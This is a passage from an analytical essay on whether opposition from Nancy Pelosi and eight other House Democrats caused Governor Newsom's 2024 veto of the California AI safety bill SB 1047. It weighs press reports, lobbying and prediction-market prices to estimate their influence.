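Salladay and Myers had access to Newsom, but it was their job to defend him. The others had no known part in the decision, and most had a stake in how people explained it. Wunderman's members benefited if the veto looked like sound economic policy. Calvin and Olle had lost, and it is easier to accept losing to money than on the merits.

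None of the seven mentions Pelosi, Lofgren or any other House member in the quoted remarks. Cutler's "organized local opposition" could include them, but the two co-sponsors and Wiener's former aide all blamed the industry or its donors. This is modest evidence that people close to the fight thought the House members mattered less than the investors. But reporters choose which remarks to print, and anyone who still had to work in California politics had reason not to criticize Pelosi by name.

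Wiener did not publicly blame Pelosi for the veto either. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he criticized Congress for its "continuing paralysis" on technology but did not mention the members who had opposed the bill. The next day, he said he was disappointed and that the issue was not going away, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Author of vetoed California AI bill says issue not going away* (2024). He planned to bring another bill to the same governor and hoped to succeed Pelosi in Congress, so his restraint reveals little about what he believed.

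Transformer, which had supported the bill, was harsher, accusing Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna of amplifying the industry's false claims. But it attributed the veto to Newsom finding it too damaging to alienate "power brokers" such as Conway, which was also an inference. Lofgren and Pelosi appear most often in these accounts, and Khanna and Eshoo noticeably less often. None of the accounts names Peters, Cárdenas, Bera, Barragán or Correa, so any influence those five had probably came from adding to the number of signatures.

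Politico's reporters called the veto one of Newsom's "least surprising moves of the year", and SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) also called it unsurprising. Both reports came after Newsom had criticized the bill on stage. When the members acted in August, the outcome was much less clear, and as far as outsiders could tell, the members could still influence it. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #40* that Newsom's decision was "still up in the air". A blogger who supported the bill wrote in *AI #78* on 22 August that the outcome would depend on Newsom alone and that "for now, he's not telling".

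### The other pressures on Newsom

The members competed for influence with people who had known Newsom for years. The Los Angeles Times reported that Conway was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. He also owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, according to Transformer. Conway was close to both Pelosi and Newsom, which makes his influence hard to separate from hers, but he didn't need her help to reach the governor.

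Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. Politico reported that opponents had hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom, but it did not name Kinney.

The Los Angeles Times reported that Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying from January through June. That total covered dozens of policies as well as SB 1047, and the period ended before any of the nine members had written a letter. Both companies had well-funded operations in Sacramento, but the total doesn't show how much they spent to defeat this bill.

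Fortune reported that OpenAI urged Newsom not to sign and argued that AI rules should be federal. Newsom therefore heard Lofgren and Eshoo's argument from the best-known AI company in the state. The blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, whose author supported the bill, complained that OpenAI's four-page letter also repeated Lofgren's warning about companies leaving California. If OpenAI took that warning from her, she may have had some indirect influence. But companies had predicted the same thing before she did, and OpenAI could easily have made the warning without her.

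Newsom also had the example of London Breed, a Democrat outside Congress who opposed the bill and held his former job as mayor of San Francisco. SiliconANGLE reported that she had warned it would undermine the city's economy, a stronger objection than the request for more work that KQED had quoted from her letter. Her objection would have been on record even if Pelosi had stayed silent.

Newsom also heard from influential people who wanted him to sign. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and the Los Angeles Times reported that more than 125 actors, producers and other entertainment figures, including prominent Democrats, signed a letter asking him to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, an appeal from the bill's side, reports that supporters made over 4,000 calls to his office in September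 and that over 7,000 people signed a petition. Fortune cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill.

Support from the AI field was more qualified, though Bengio and Hinton backed the bill without reservation. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. The letter was not an endorsement, but it made it harder to argue that the bill would ruin the industry. Elon Musk said the bill was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. Musk had been moving to the right, and the Los Angeles Times noted that his relationship with Newsom had soured, so his support was unlikely to help Newsom with other Democrats.

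The bill's opponents had plenty of money, lobbyists and personal access to the governor, but less support from senior Democrats. Without the nine House members, Newsom could still have pointed to Breed and the seven Assembly Democrats who voted no, but none of them had Pelosi's national standing.

### Three ways the letters could have mattered

Newsom's earlier remarks and his veto message give little sign that the members persuaded him the bill was bad. His position changed little after he heard from them, and his reasons were not much closer to theirs than to other opponents'.

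The accounts also do not describe Newsom discussing the bill with any of the nine. SiliconANGLE included Pelosi among the people whose "intense lobbying" Newsom faced, but that could refer to her public statement. Politico reported that Lofgren contacted other lawmakers before a key vote and asked them to reject the bill, but she is not known to have lobbied Newsom personally. Pelosi and Newsom were close enough that a private call would not be surprising, so persuasion remains possible, but there is little sign of it.

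Opposition from well-known Democrats may also have given Newsom political cover. On this account, he already leaned toward a veto but worried about how it would look, since his own party had passed the bill and voters liked it. The opposition let him present the question as a disagreement within the party instead of a choice between the party and its donors. If so, he could have rejected the Democrats' arguments and still benefited from their opposition.

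Newsom said that the bill had "divided so many folks", and reporters covering the veto made the same point. SiliconANGLE wrote that he had sided with most of Silicon Valley "and a number of leading Democrats". BNN Bloomberg listed Pelosi before OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among the bill's critics. If Pelosi had said nothing, the best-known opponents in reports like these would have been companies and investors.

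Newsom's veto message doesn't mention the members, but that is only weak evidence against this explanation. Naming them would have reminded readers of Pelosi's rivalry with Wiener, and Newsom lost little by leaving her out because reporters were going to mention her anyway.

Newsom could also have read the letters as a warning that signing the bill would hurt him politically. On this view, a statement from Pelosi was evidence that influential Democrats and their donors cared about the bill and would remember his decision. Stewart's explanation is similar, and KQED reported that some people wondered whether Newsom, with his presidential ambitions, might be unwilling to make enemies among those profiting from AI. After the veto, the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman praised Newsom's leadership.

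However, Newsom knew Conway and other donors personally, and their lobbyists knew him, so he could learn what they wanted without reading a letter from Congress. He may have learned more from Pelosi's statement, because she so rarely objected to a state bill. In *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion among people who followed the betting on the bill, one participant believed she had never before opposed a bill by a California Democrat. The participant was writing from memory, but if the claim was even roughly true, Pelosi's decision to speak would have shown Newsom how strongly she felt.

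Industry opposition did not always stop Newsom from signing technology bills. In the same session, he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. But in 2023 and 2024 he vetoed bills that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, although the Teamsters union supported them. The Los Angeles Times mentioned no campaign by House Democrats in its account of those vetoes. Newsom could evidently side with technology companies against a major Democratic ally without help from Congress, at least when he thought a bill threatened innovation.

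Political cover fits this record better than persuasion. It is harder to assess whether the opposition warned Newsom that signing would hurt him politically, because he would have acted much the same way under direct pressure from donors. All three could also have operated together, since Pelosi's opposition could have both reassured Newsom about a veto and made signing less attractive.

### What the betting markets can show

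Prediction markets are one way to check these accounts, because traders bet before they knew the outcome. A price of 46 cents for a share that pays $1 if a bill becomes law implies a chance of about 46 percent. If prices had dropped when the members wrote, that would suggest traders thought the letters made a veto more likely.

Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) opened on 6 August, the day before Lofgren's first letter, and eventually had 118 forecasters. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*, which copies a question from the betting site Polymarket, lists $554,000 in trading by 519 traders. Archived copies of these questions, and of the main one on the play-money site Manifold, do not include prices for 7 to 19 August.

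Even a complete record would be hard to interpret, because something else happened on nearly every important date. On 7 August, the Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file. On 15 August, the eight members sent the joint letter "shortly before" the same committee passed the bill with Wiener's amendments, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. The amended text appeared on 19 August, the date of the Rivas letter. Pelosi's statement on 16 August overlapped least with other events, but traders may still have been reacting to the amendments.

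The problem is worst on 15 August. The Legislature had not yet voted, so the price reflected both the chance that the bill would pass and the chance that Newsom would then let it become law. Suppose traders put the first at 80 percent and the second at 50 percent, which gives 40 percent overall. If the committee vote raised the first to 95 percent and the letter cut the second to 42 percent, the overall chance would still be about 40 percent, and the price would barely move despite the letter's real effect.

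The September prices are easier to interpret, because the bill had passed and only Newsom's decision remained. On 17 September, the day he spoke at Dreamforce, Polymarket's implied chance of the bill becoming law fell from 46 percent to 20 percent. An undated snapshot of Manifold's market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* showed a veto at 77 percent, a signature at 17 percent and no action, which would also have made the bill law, at 6 percent.

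Traders had known for a month that all nine members opposed the bill, yet they put the chance of a veto at only 54 percent, so they evidently did not think Pelosi had settled the outcome. Newsom's own words then moved the price by 26 points in a day. Still, 54 percent was far above the roughly 15 percent of bills that California governors veto, a figure cited in the online discussion. One participant put the chance at 80 percent because Newsom would not want to anger Big Tech or Pelosi, and another put it at about 60 percent. These people had thought hard about the question, but they had no inside knowledge and did not separate Pelosi's influence from the industry's.

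### Whether he would have vetoed it without them

The best argument that Newsom would have vetoed the bill without the members' opposition starts with his record. He had warned against over-regulating AI before any of them wrote, and he had rejected other bills that he thought would hold technology back. He also depended on the industry for tax revenue and campaign money, and its investors and lobbyists could reach him directly. The members contributed few of the arguments he used, and supporters of the bill who had good reason to resent Pelosi blamed the industry instead.

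The best argument that the members of Congress changed the outcome is that Newsom's decision was closer than it later looked. Newsom said the last caller could tip it, and traders also considered it close until he criticized the bill in mid-September. Most Democrats in the Legislature had voted for the bill, a major union wanted it, and polls showed strong public support. A governor with national ambitions might have hesitated to veto it if its best-known opponents had been Meta, OpenAI and Marc Andreessen. Because Pelosi and eight colleagues had publicly opposed it too, he could veto it without appearing to abandon his party.

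The Polymarket price allows a rough estimate of how much the members' opposition mattered. Just before Newsom's Dreamforce remarks, when their opposition was already known, the price implied a 54 percent chance of a veto. Suppose their opposition had added 10 points, so that the chance would otherwise have been 44 percent. In 100 similar situations, Newsom would then veto the bill 54 times, and 10 of those vetoes, or about 19 percent, would depend on the members' opposition.

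| Points the members added to the chance of a veto | Chance that the veto depended on them | Chance that it would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 19% | 81% |
| 20 | 37% | 63% |

This calculation assumes that the members' opposition never made a veto less likely, and the number of points it added to the likelihood is a judgement. Ten points is reasonable for one group among many opponents, especially one that included Pelosi. Five would be more accurate if Newsom had privately decided by the summer, and 20 if he was as undecided as he claimed.

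Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, but that does little to narrow down why he vetoed SB 1047. *Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) discusses the lessons Wiener drew from the earlier defeat. None of the nine members had campaigned against the new bill, but it also had lighter requirements, and large developers had accepted it. Any of these differences could explain why Newsom signed it.

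A reasonable estimate of the chance that Newsom would have vetoed SB 1047 without the nine members' opposition is about 80 percent, with a plausible range of 60 to 90 percent. Pelosi accounts for most of the remaining chance, because she was the closest to Newsom and her opposition was the hardest for the bill's supporters to dismiss. Evidence that she called him in September would lower the estimate toward 60 percent, while evidence that he had told his staff in July to expect a veto would raise it above 90 percent.
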